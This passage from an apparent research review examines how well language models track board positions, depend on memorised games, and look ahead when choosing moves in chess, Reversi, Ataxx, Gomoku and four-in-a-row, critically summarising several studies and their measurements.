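Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained the models on Reversi moves and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as separate concepts instead of using an unrelated probe for each square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025)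 summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it.

However, the board the model encodes is not always reliable. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a criticism by Vafa and colleagues that the version trained on championship games can treat the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. Vafa and colleagues did not find these problems in the version trained on random games, so the cause may be that the championship games are far fewer or follow predictable patterns.

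Cao and colleagues found that the random-game version gets less reliable as a game goes on, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1% by move 58. The 0.01% error rate is lower because it counts only the top prediction and averages over whole games. The researchers could also detect some violations from how far the network's internal activity moved between one ply and the next. This measure ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of several ways of breaking the activity into simpler features raised that to 75%.

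None of this is evidence of planning. The main network was trained on games between players who moved at random, so it had no strategy to learn. The probes recover the current position, while planning requires comparing possible future positions. The experiments show that a network can learn to track a board from text alone, which weakens any claim that language models cannot do so in principle. But these networks were trained specifically on millions of Reversi moves or on large collections of games, and a general chatbot may not have learned the same skill.

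### Which game is hardest to track?

The four games differ greatly in how much of the board one move can change.

| Game | Cells changed by one move | Greatest distance from the cell played | What makes a move legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 1 | 0 | The cell is empty |
| Chess | 2 to 4 | 7 | The piece can get there and its own king is safe |
| Ataxx | 1 to 10 | 2 | The cell is empty and one of the player's pieces is close enough |
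| Reversi | 2 to 19 | 6 | At least one of up to eight lines encloses enemy discs |

A Reversi move changes the most squares when a disc placed in a corner flips six others along each of three lines. An Ataxx move changes the most when a piece jumps, emptying one cell and filling another, and converts eight neighbours. A chess move changes few squares, but it can open a line for another piece on the far side of the board.

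Applying a given move should therefore be easiest in Gomoku and hardest in Reversi, with Ataxx and chess in between. Finding the legal moves should be hardest in chess. Errors should also spread more in Reversi, where a disc of the wrong colour can make later flips wrong, than in Gomoku, where a misremembered stone stays a single wrong cell.

The results from Świechowski and colleagues support only part of this. Games in which a move fills one cell were by far the easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was perfect in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, the closest game to Gomoku in the set, both at listing legal moves and after ten moves. Chess was the hardest of the games compared here for listing legal moves, as expected. But when the models only had to apply one given move, Reversi was not clearly harder than chess:

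| Model | Reversi, version 1 | Reversi, version 2 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Across all 35 games, models tended to do worse when a move changed more facts, with correlations ranging from −0.12 for GPT-OSS 120B to −0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B. The complexity of the rules may matter more than the amount of change on the board. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance correlated more strongly with the number of layers of rules it had to combine to get the next position (−0.53) than with the number of facts changed (−0.36).

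Board size also matters. The model in LLM-Gomoku often chose occupied cells even though Gomoku has the simplest moves of the four games, perhaps because there are 225 cells to check. There seem to be no measurements of this kind for Ataxx.

### Legal-move lists, boards and move histories

Giving a model a list of legal moves prevents most illegal moves, but the list can also reveal part of the answer. In Reversi, it shows where the opponent's discs can be flipped. In chess, standard notation marks a check with "+" and a checkmate with "#", so a list in that notation may point out the winning move. BotzoneBench provides a list for every game here except Gomoku, so most losses in the other games must come from misjudging how a move changes the board or from choosing badly, unless models ignored the list.

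Some models make up illegal moves even when they are given a list of the legal ones. The "Mistakes" score in *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* counts these moves together with replies that break the required format. Reporting the two separately would be more informative, because a clearer prompt might fix the formatting errors without improving the model's grasp of the position.

Whether a model receives a board or a move history affects how much it has to track. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that FEN, the one-line chess notation, records a single position precisely but has no history, while PGN, a list of the moves played, has to be replayed to recover the position. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) adds that a legal move list always leads to exactly one position. A model given only the moves therefore has all the information it needs, but has to work out the position itself.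 If it gets a fresh board every turn, a tracking error doesn't carry over to the next move.

FEN still requires some decoding. The row "3k2p1" means three empty squares, a black king, two empty squares, a black pawn and one more empty square. To find the pawn's column, the model has to add up the digits before it and count the pieces. People can see columns more easily in a drawn grid, but a language model reads the grid as a sequence of characters too, so it may not get the same benefit.

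Few studies have measured these effects cleanly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained two small models on chess and compared prompts with and without legal moves, and FEN with PGN. The study then used FEN with a legal-move list because this format kept the prompt short while maintaining the best performance.

The work by Świechowski and colleagues also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it has to replay moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied a chess move correctly 85% of the time when it received the current position. When it had to work from the starting position in the rules, it was right 60% of the time after one move and 25% after ten. The drop at one move probably comes partly from setting up the initial position, since there was no long game to track. With 20 tests per figure, it could also be partly chance.

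### Positions that exist only in a plan

A model that is given the current board still has to track changes to it, because looking ahead means imagining the board after its own move, then after the reply, and so on. In the Chinese chess tests, about a third of the lines the models tried stopped at an illegal move, although the models were given the current position.

Pricope's RetroChessBench shows a similar problem in a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Its puzzles give a chess position and ask which moves could have led to it. Astra received the position as both text and a picture, but without tools it gave the wrong final answer in 22 of 24 attempts. (Pricope chose the puzzles partly because Astra had failed them, so this isn't a fair measure of its general ability.)

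One puzzle asked for a legal game of exactly 45 plies that ends in the given position. Astra found a 47-ply game and argued that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path. In a valid 45-ply game, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. Astra had treated the pawn as if it were always on g6. Pricope cautions that this analysis identifies the mistake in Astra's argument but not its cause inside the model.

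This makes it hard to distinguish errors in reading the board and errors in planning by the moves alone. A researcher could ask a model to write out the full board after every ply of the line it is considering, and compare each board with the true position. If the boards are wrong, the model is planning with positions that could not occur. If they are right and the model still picks a losing move, it stopped searching too soon, missed a reply or misjudged the final position.

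## How much of the skill is memory of games in the training data?

A model can read the board correctly and play the best move without planning, because it may have seen the position, or one much like it, in training. This is most likely in chess, where Wen and colleagues call the supply of human games and positions online "near-infinite". *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used a database of more than 2.7 million games played by strong players since 1952, and *Generalization or Memorization* used 13.3 million positions from the public puzzle collection on Lichess. These figures don't measure how much chess a particular model was trained on, which is usually unknown because AI companies rarely publish their training data.

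No comparable counts seem to exist for the other three games, so any ranking of them has to be inferred. Reversi has strategy books, world championships and records of human games. Gomoku has a long professional tradition, much of it recorded in Japanese. Far less has probably been written about either game than about chess. Ataxx has little research and no comparable tournament tradition, so it probably appears least in models' training data.

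### How far can exact memory reach?

Even in chess, a player can't get far by remembering exact positions. About 400 positions are possible after one move by each side, and about 200,000 after two. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games in which each side always played one of Stockfish's top three moves, then looked up every position in the database. New positions began to appear after move nine, and coverage was lowest around move 30. (Human games can stay in known territory longer, since players have analysed some openings more than 30 moves deep.)

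Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found a matching pattern in Google's Game Arena. Stockfish's evaluations showed that the models played about equally well in the opening, then the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middlegame. This could be because the models share knowledge of openings, or because early positions offer many reasonable moves and few chances to lose the game.

Beyond the opening, a model that relies on memory has to use patterns rather than exact positions, and patterns can be enough to solve many puzzles. KinGPT, the tiny chess-puzzle model from *Generalization or Memorization*, learned only from positions paired with their best moves. One version, trained on 13.3 million Lichess positions that did not appear in the test, solved 72% of 300 puzzles that required checkmate in one to three moves, without writing any reasoning. ChessGPT, a language model more than 100 times larger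 that had trained on chess games and websites, solved 16%.

A version of KinGPT trained on positions from Stockfish's own games solved only 2% of the puzzles. The paper attributes the gap between the two versions mainly to the type of position they trained on, but the stronger one also trained on 244 times as many positions. Either way, a good puzzle score doesn't show that a model looked ahead.

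### Grading positions by familiarity

Pleiss and colleagues tested directly whether models play worse in unfamiliar positions. They generated 500 positions of each of these types:

- **Openings:** positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- **Scrambled openings:** positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and absent from the database. They still look roughly like the early part of a game.
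- **Random boards:** two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, placed at random. Almost nothing about them resembles a normal game.

Between August and October 2025, they gave three generations of OpenAI models each position in FEN notation and asked for the best move. They ran GPT-5 at both minimal and moderate reasoning effort. The table shows the share of moves that were legal, followed by the average centipawn loss of those legal moves compared with Stockfish's choice.

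| Model | Openings | Scrambled openings | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37%, 54 | 18%, 394 | 4%, 749 |
| GPT-4o | 86%, 36 | 72%, 325 | 32%, 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 97%, 26 | 79%, 292 | 35%, 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 100%, 9 | 100%, 70 | 88%, 186 |

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a careless move does more damage on a random board, where pieces are often undefended. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a player that picks legal moves at random. In openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much per move as the random player. On random boards, none of the models without extended reasoning did better than the random player.

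Pleiss and colleagues conclude that play "collapses to random levels" in unfamiliar positions, but this doesn't fit their results for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which lost about a third as much per legal move on random boards as it did with minimal reasoning. They also project that progress on unfamiliar positions will nearly stop within two model generations, based on just two steps between generations and without counting the gains from reasoning. The models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

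### What does more reasoning add?

GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on random boards as in openings. Pleiss and colleagues found that each token helped less in unfamiliar positions, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model make use of what it remembers. But this result depends on how they measure improvement. They divide the reduction in loss by the loss that remains, which favours openings because so little loss remains there. Measured in centipawns, each token helped more in unfamiliar positions. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 here:

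| Positions | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Tokens used | Centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 56 | 9 | 3,400 | 13 |
| Scrambled openings | 441 | 70 | 11,800 | 31 |
| Random boards | 838 | 287 | 17,000 | 33 |

Models also had much less room to improve in openings, so neither measure is enough to tell whether they use reasoning to recall memories or to work out new moves. But the large gains on random boards are hard to explain by recall alone.

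### Unfamiliar boards are different in other ways

The random boards are less familiar than normal positions, but they also differ in how often the player to move is in check, which is 54% of the time compared with 0.4% in the openings. A player in check has few legal moves, so a model that doesn't account for the check will usually make an illegal one. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check, but on only 0.9% of the others. Its remaining illegal moves were therefore almost all failures to deal with check. The weaker models also made more illegal moves on random boards when they weren't in check.

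The notation is unfamiliar too. Common strings tend to get longer tokens, so the row "rnbqkbnr", which describes Black's pieces at the start of every normal game, may need only a few tokens, while a random row may break into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. The model could then misread the board before it begins to plan. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that relying on familiar strings is itself a way of relying on memory. That is a fair criticism of the model's ability to generalise, but it doesn't show that the model plans badly, because a good planner would also fail if it misread the position. Describing the same boards in several ways, such as FEN, a grid and a list of pieces, would help separate misreading from bad planning.

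A limit on answer length can also distort the results. When Pleiss and colleagues later added a Claude model, they limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. It reached the limit on 40% of the random boards because it began to reason in text, although the prompt asked only for a move and a short explanation. Its illegal-move rate on random boards was 72% including the cut-off answers and 54% excluding them. In openings, the rate was 2%.

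### Changing the game

Altering a known game is another way to make memory less useful. How to interpret a drop in performance depends on which parts of the game stay the same.

| Change | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled back row (Chess960) | The goal and nearly all the rules | Openings and the usual placement of pieces |
| Horde | How most pieces move | White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all |
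| Renamed pieces and terms | Every position and legal move | The words in the rules |

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tries the first two changes on a network trained to copy Stockfish's moves. Unlike GPT-5, it plays only chess and has no reasoning trace. The researchers trained it on about 526 million positions, after removing boards that can arise only when a pawn is promoted, such as those with three white queens.

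The network completely solved 54.7% of puzzles on such boards, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Its moves were legal 96% of the time from Chess960 starting positions and 90% of the time on extreme boards with up to 15 white knights. On the extreme boards, though, it found Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. It had learned the rules well enough to apply them to strange boards, but its ability to choose good moves didn't carry over to the extreme ones.

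In full games against five weak versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating relative to the average of those opponents was about 240 points lower in Chess960. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the drop wasn't simply because the network could no longer recite openings. The positions that followed were probably still unusual enough to make the patterns it had learned less useful. In Horde it came last, though it won 107 of 500 games against a version of Stockfish adapted for chess variants.

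Renaming is a cleaner change because it leaves the game tree untouched. If performance drops, the game itself cannot have become harder to plan. These are the shares of completely correct results in the five-move task from *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*:

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro, chess | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all games | GPT-OSS 120B, all games |
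|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 73% | 39% |
| Random strings | 55% | 64% | 8% |
| Numbered terms such as "term1" | 55% | 58% | 8% |
| Unrelated words | 25% | 52% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with random strings was small enough to be chance, so the model didn't depend much on recognising the names, but GPT-OSS 120B evidently did. As in Reversi, unrelated words lowered performance the most, probably because their everyday meanings made the rules harder to follow. These tests only measured whether the models could follow the rules, so even a large drop would not show that they had stopped planning. With numbered terms, Gemini's shortfall grew from 9 to 18 percentage points as the number of moves rose from one to ten, so small difficulties in reading the rules can be mistaken for an inability to plan far ahead.

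When a game's rules are changed, a model may also follow the rules it expects instead of the ones in the prompt. In the game Farmers, for example, the written rules accidentally make a player's other goods disappear after a purchase, but the Gemini models kept the goods, as common sense would suggest. Similarly, a model that lost at an altered version of chess might have been planning sensibly for ordinary chess.

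### Human experts use memory too

Strong human players also rely on stored patterns, so a model that relies on memory doesn't necessarily lack skill. The chess network provides some indirect evidence. Although it fell well behind Stockfish in Chess960, its Lichess rating against humans and other programs was about the same as in standard chess (1571 and 1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pieces also hurts human players, while Stockfish searches for the best move in either game. The comparison is rough because the two games have different players and separate rating pools.

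Pleiss and colleagues did not test humans on their positions, and they accept that people might also choose weaker moves on random boards. They consider illegal moves better evidence that models differ from people, because the rules are the same on every board and a person who knows them should only get slower. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which players had to spot double checks with letters in place of the usual piece symbols. Both experts and novices took longer but still made errors less than 1% of the time. Spotting double checks is much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded random board, so the result supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

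Human experts also check whether a pattern applies. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested whether a language model trained on the board game Go can do this. Atari is a move that leaves a group of enemy stones one step from capture. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the place of a single stone, which made the same move atari in one position but not in the other. The model labelled both correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs, and called both atari in 58.1%. When it wrongly labelled a move atari, it also tended to prefer that move to a much better one, although the preference was clear in only about a tenth of cases. It had apparently learned what an atari tends to look like without reliably counting the empty points around the stones. The study tested one fairly small model, so better ones may not share the weakness.

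Whether memory spoils a test therefore depends on what the test is for. If it measures how well a model plays chess, remembered openings and patterns are a legitimate part of the model's skill, as they are for a grandmaster. Memory can even be part of planning, when a player recalls a few promising moves and then works out which is best. But it spoils a test of planning when the model can recall the answer without comparing where the moves lead. It also spoils comparisons between games, because a model might do better at chess than at Ataxx simply from having more chess in its training data.

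### Is Ataxx a cleaner test?

Ataxx is useful for testing planning because there are few games, openings or annotated positions for a model to remember. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* uses four-in-a-row rather than chess or Go partly for this reason. But nobody has measured how much Ataxx material models were trained on, and a model can reuse strategies from better-known games, such as taking as many pieces as possible.

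Ataxx reduces the role of memorized games, but a poor result is harder to interpret than one in chess. The model may be struggling with an unfamiliar grid or the rule for jumps rather than with planning. BotzoneBench's ladder doesn't help much, because its first three Ataxx levels are ranked very close together on the site. Researchers also have no proven result for the game and far less published analysis to check a model's moves against.

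Ataxx could be more useful as a control. Researchers could have the same models play chess and Ataxx from normal and shuffled starting positions, with an engine scoring every move. Shuffling should remove much of the benefit of memory in chess but very little in Ataxx. If performance relative to a random player dropped much more in chess, memory would be the likely reason. If it dropped about equally in both games, the shuffled positions would probably just be harder to play.

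## Do models look ahead when they choose a move?

Models often write things like "if I play here, they have to block there" in their reasoning traces, but they can then choose a move for some other reason. Researchers therefore need to know how far ahead the written analysis goes and whether the choice of move depends on it.

In May 2026, Sixing Chen and colleagues tested both in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They used four-in-a-row, a relative of Gomoku played on a four-by-nine board. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell, and the first to get four in a row wins. Models have probably seen much less of this game than of chess, and psychologists had already studied how people plan in it.

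### From reasoning traces to search trees

The tournament had 27 entrants, and every pair played four games, for 1,404 games in all. Many developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 14 entrants with complete traces. GPT-OSS-120B counts as two of these because it entered at both medium and high reasoning effort. The 14 entrants produced 9,696 traces.

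GPT-5 turned the moves mentioned in each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the playing model's candidate moves, the second holds the opponent's replies, and so on. For 140 traces, a person also drew the tree by hand. The two versions matched exactly 75% of the time, and when they didn't, they typically differed by a single move. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at the first level but only 84% at the fourth. It also added moves that weren't in the hand-drawn trees at a rate similar to the rate at which it missed moves, so it didn't make the searches look systematically shallower than they were.

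The models' trees were shallow, with average maximum depths ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. A model with an average of 1.00 lists moves it could play and hardly ever includes the opponent's reply.

Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no measurable difference among models with similar breadth. This is weak evidence that depth is useless, because there were only 14 entrants and those that searched widely also tended to search deeply. The two versions of GPT-OSS-120B make a better comparison because they differ only in reasoning effort. The high-effort version built larger trees and won more games, so the extra reasoning helped, but it is unclear which part of it did.

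### Two ways to use the same tree

To find out whether the deeper moves influenced the choice, Sixing Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's moves from its trees. They needed a score for every position, and used this heuristic:

h = w₀ × (own centrality − opponent's centrality) + Σ wᵢ × (C₁ × own patternsᵢ − C₂ × opponent's patternsᵢ)

Centrality is higher for pieces near the middle of the board. The patterns are connected pairs, pairs with a gap, threes and fours, and they count only if the opponent hasn't blocked the line. The weights *w* set how much each feature matters. With C₁ and C₂, the threats of the player about to move can count for more or less than the other player's.

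The full-tree model applies this score at the ends of the tree and works backwards by minimax. The myopic model scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything below it. The two can disagree, as in this composed position with White to move:

```
    a b c d e f g h i
1   W . . . . . . . W
2   . B W W . . . . .
3   . . . . . B B . .
4   . . . . . B . B W
```

To keep the example simple, the score is the number of White's threes minus the number of Black's, with a small bonus for central pieces. A three is three pieces in a line of four cells with the fourth cell empty.

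| White's move | Score right after it | Black's forced reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2 | +1 | f2 | −2 |
| f2 | +1 | e2 | 0 |

White's moves at e2 and f2 both threaten to complete the line from c2 to f2, so Black has to take whichever of the two cells White leaves open. If White plays e2, Black's block on f2 also makes two threes, one in the f column and one on the diagonal from e1 to h4. White can't stop both and loses. If White plays f2, Black's block on e2 makes no three, so the full-tree model picks f2. The myopic model rates the two threats equally and picks e2 because it is closer to the centre.

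A myopic player still notices the opponent's threats that are already on the board, but it misses those that the next reply will create. If Black had a three, for example, that three would lower the score of any move that failed to block it.

### The myopic model predicts better

Each prediction model assigns a probability to every candidate move, and the better model gives higher probabilities to the moves actually played. Of the 14 entrants, 13 had enough usable data, and the myopic model did better for all 13. On turns where only one of the two models predicted the move played, the myopic model was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times.

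Sixing Chen and colleagues also fitted a compromise between the two:

V = (1 − γ) × score of the position + γ × value worked back from deeper moves

This is the myopic model when γ is 0 and the full-tree model when γ is 1. The best-fitting γ was near 0 for every language model. In the example above, even a fairly small γ would have switched the choice from e2 to f2.

Replacing the patterns with a more general set, which counts each side's pieces in every line of four, made the result slightly less clear-cut. The myopic model still did better for all 13, but γ rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. The deeper moves may have had some influence in these models.

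The comparison may also put the full-tree model at a disadvantage. A trace often includes the opponent's reply to one candidate move but not to another. The full-tree model then compares a position where the opponent has just added a piece with one where the language model has just added one, and the side that has just moved tends to look better. The factors C₁ and C₂ can correct only part of this bias. The myopic model avoids it by scoring every candidate at the same point.

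The researchers checked that their method could tell the two kinds of player apart. They simulated players of each kind, using each language model's own trees, and the method identified both kinds correctly for 12 of the 13. But the simulated players used the same scores as the prediction models, so the check doesn't rule out the possibility that a language model looks ahead only to spot a forced loss and ignores how many pairs are on the board at the end of the line.

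### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Predicting moves from the trees shows only which parts of the reasoning correlate with the choice. To test for cause and effect, Sixing Chen and colleagues first had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, label each paragraph in the traces of three models by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it mentioned. They then deleted paragraphs, fed the shortened traces back to the three models and made them answer immediately.

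The table shows how often the three models changed their move, with one figure per model in each cell. As a control, the researchers made the same cuts to the largest branch that analysed a rejected move. They deleted the final decision in every version so that the models couldn't copy it.

| Text removed or restored | Cuts to the chosen move's analysis | Cuts to a rejected move's analysis |
|---|---|---|
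| All analysis of the move removed | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs mentioning only first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Paragraphs mentioning only the opponent's replies restored as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. Deleting all the analysis of the chosen move had a large effect, so the reasoning influences the answer. But restoring just the shallowest paragraphs brought back the original move in almost every case, and restoring the replies as well added very little.

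The researchers conclude that the models write out deep analysis but fail to act on it. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that a model can repeat its choice without seeing the deeper lines again. The model may still have needed those lines to make the choice in the first place. A sentence such as "f2 is the safest move" mentions only a first move, so it would count as shallow and be shown to the model again, even if the model reached that verdict by working through the replies. A stronger test would delete the deeper lines before the model reaches a verdict, and then let it continue reasoning.

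A written plan can also fail to match the actual board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives examples from models trained on tic-tac-toe. In one, the plan is to force a win by making the opponent block in the centre, which is already occupied. The chosen move is still optimal by minimax, but only two squares are empty and both have the same value, so any legal move would have been optimal. In a second example, the model's output describes two O pieces and one empty square, when the board has one O and six empty squares. The chosen move is again optimal.

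### Why would a model ignore its own analysis?

Sixing Chen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, which could all be true at once. The models' architecture may be bad at carrying values back up a tree when the relevant facts are scattered over a long text. The models may have learned to judge moves by something other than minimax, such as reacting to the most obvious threats. Or ignoring distant positions may be sensible, because the models often get those positions wrong.

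The last explanation fits the Chinese chess tests, in which many of the lines that models tried stopped at an illegal move. A model that predicts positions this unreliably might well choose better moves without looking ahead.

The findings come from one game and from models, all from 2025 or earlier, whose full reasoning is available to read. The method can't be used on models that provide only summaries of their reasoning, so the findings don't establish whether the strongest models of late 2026 are also myopic.

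### How far ahead do people look?

The researchers compare the models with human players. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimates that people plan 4 to 6 plies ahead in the same game. A person's search can't be observed directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues built a simulated player that scores positions by their patterns, searches the most promising lines and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They adjusted it until it predicted each person's moves as well as possible, and it got 40.8% of moves right, far above chance. Planning depth is the length of the best line the simulated player finds.

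The estimate is higher than what players report and what earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that only the first few moves of such a line amount to a concrete plan. Their simulated player also keeps searching after its decision has settled, and a rule that stops it earlier lowers the estimate. A depth of 5 for a person and 2 for a language model therefore don't measure the same thing. Fitting the simulated player to the language models' moves, without using their traces, would allow a fairer comparison.

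People planned further ahead with practice. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents and gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while the players' evaluations got slightly worse. They found the same increase in planning depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app. For the thirty players, noticing what was already on the board contributed at least as much to improvement as planning further ahead. The contrast with language models is therefore less sharp than Sixing Chen and colleagues suggest when they claim that human expertise rests mainly on deeper search.

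Giving people 20 seconds per move instead of 5 also increased their estimated search depth, but they overlooked more patterns. The two effects seem to have cancelled out, since people didn't play better.

People who have never played a game seem to look ahead much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 121 games in which players try to line up pieces, with different boards and rules. In one experiment, 302 people each played a few of these games and tic-tac-toe, once each. The researchers compared three simulated players: one that moves at random, one that looks a single step ahead, and one that searches about five plies deep. The one-step player matched people's moves best in 37 of 41 games. On average, it assigned about 1.7 times as much probability to the move a person made as the five-ply player did.

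The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which most people know well, and some games where completing a line loses. Late in a game, when fewer moves were left to consider, deeper search predicted people's moves about as well as one-step search. The deeper search also used a more elaborate evaluation, so the two differed in more than depth.

By this measure, the language models in the four-in-a-row tournament resemble people playing a new game for the first time. But Sixing Chen and colleagues point out that thinking tires people, which gives beginners a reason not to start a long analysis they won't use. A language model may face no such pressure and can produce pages of analysis that don't affect its move.

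### Adding a search procedure

Other researchers have given language models a search procedure, which shows what the models can do when positions further ahead are certain to affect the choice of move. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) does this in two ways. Both start from a network called MAV, which has the same architecture as Google's Gemini models but learned only from game data written as text. MAV can list the legal moves in a position, estimate the chance of winning after each, and write out the board that results from a given move.

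In external search, a separate program decides which positions MAV should look at:

1. MAV lists the moves in the current position with their values.
2. The program follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
3. MAV writes out that board, its legal moves and their values.
4. The program passes the best of those values back up the line and updates the averages.
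5. After a set number of rounds, it plays the move it has explored most often.

This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaZero uses. At each step down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest total of

average value + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

*P* is the preference derived from MAV's values, and *c* is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The second term shrinks each time the program tries a move, so the program gradually shifts from moves with disappointing results to others.

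Many such systems rely on a separate program that knows the rules. MAV instead keeps track of the board itself, except in Hex, where it was not adequately trained to do so. It makes very few mistakes. In chess, it updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated positions unlike anything in a normal game.

Search improved play in all four games:

| Game | MAV without search | Gain with 100 rounds | Gain with 500 rounds | Gain with 1,000 rounds |
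|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1317 | +118 | +275 | +316 |
| Chess960 | 1213 | +164 | +293 | +348 |
| Connect Four | 98 | +244 | +347 | +401 |
| Hex | 713 | +171 | +335 | not tested |

(Each game has its own rating scale. Some of the gain comes from a better way of reading MAV's estimates, which the searching versions use. On its own, this is worth 50 points in chess and 65 in Chess960. Schultz and colleagues don't report it separately for the other two games.)

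Search helped more in Connect Four than in the other games at every budget tested there, although the gap narrowed as the number of rounds grew. Forced sequences often decide Connect Four games, and a program that estimates values without search can easily miss one. The search is slow, however, taking about 40 seconds per move with 100 rounds and 12 minutes with 2,000.

In internal search, the model does the searching itself, without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on search trees written as text, built from positions that an engine had evaluated. Given a position and the depth and breadth to use, the model writes the whole tree, works the values back to the top and names its move in a single answer. It produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when the tree was larger. In one position, it first preferred a queen move, then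 found the only winning move after writing out the replies.

Sixing Chen and colleagues failed to find this behaviour in general-purpose models. Its presence in MAV also weakens their suggestion that the architecture may be the obstacle, since MAV shares the architecture of a standard language model. Training may explain the difference. MAV was trained on examples in which the deeper values determined the move, and it had already learned to evaluate chess from 3.1 billion positions. A general-purpose model has usually had much less practice at evaluating positions, and its training may reward a good final answer whether or not the analysis led to it. Sixing Chen and colleagues suggest training that rewards models for using what they find deeper in the tree.

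In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, the language model does even less during play. The model reads the rules and some sample games and writes a Python program that applies the rules. A conventional search procedure then uses this program to plan. Language models are good at writing code, but here the search does the looking ahead, so a win is little evidence about whether the model itself can plan.

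### An engine's network inside a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by joining a small language model to the chess network Leela. It is rated close to the median grandmaster on Lichess. When it plays, it writes an analysis of the position and names a move, without running a search program.

The researchers built QUEEN in stages. They first added layers through which the language model receives Leela's internal signals, and trained these layers with questions about the current position and positions up to eight plies later. After this training, the system correctly answered 96% of the hardest type of questions, such as which pieces attack a given square after several moves. They then trained it on about 8,400 sample analyses by GPT-5.6-Sol, after which its rating was 1782.

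The next stage used search, but only for training. The model proposed three moves and analysed the position after each one. A second language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and the researchers trained the model on the result. The model's first answer then included conclusions that had previously required looking one ply further. Stockfish replaced bad candidate moves and filtered out explanations that made the play worse. Seven rounds raised the model's rating from 1782 to 2697, with one drop along the way.

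Bhaskar and colleagues also tested how much the system depends on Leela by giving the language model a written list of the pieces instead, with the same questions and sample analyses. Its rating was then at the floor of 514. This should be compared with 1782, the rating with Leela before the seven rounds of search training, because they didn't repeat that training without Leela. On tactical puzzles, the share of first moves without a serious mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

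Leela wasn't enough by itself, though. When the researchers kept it but skipped the training questions, the rating was also 514. The language model evidently had to learn to interpret the network's information before it could use it.

QUEEN's rating is therefore a poor guide to what language models can do on their own, and QUEEN is weaker than the network inside it. The researchers argue that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela, because it chose a different move in 53.8% of the positions they examined. But they had picked positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, where two strong players would often disagree. Positions where Leela's first choice is a mistake would be more informative. If QUEEN often avoided those mistakes, its written analysis would probably be helping it choose moves.

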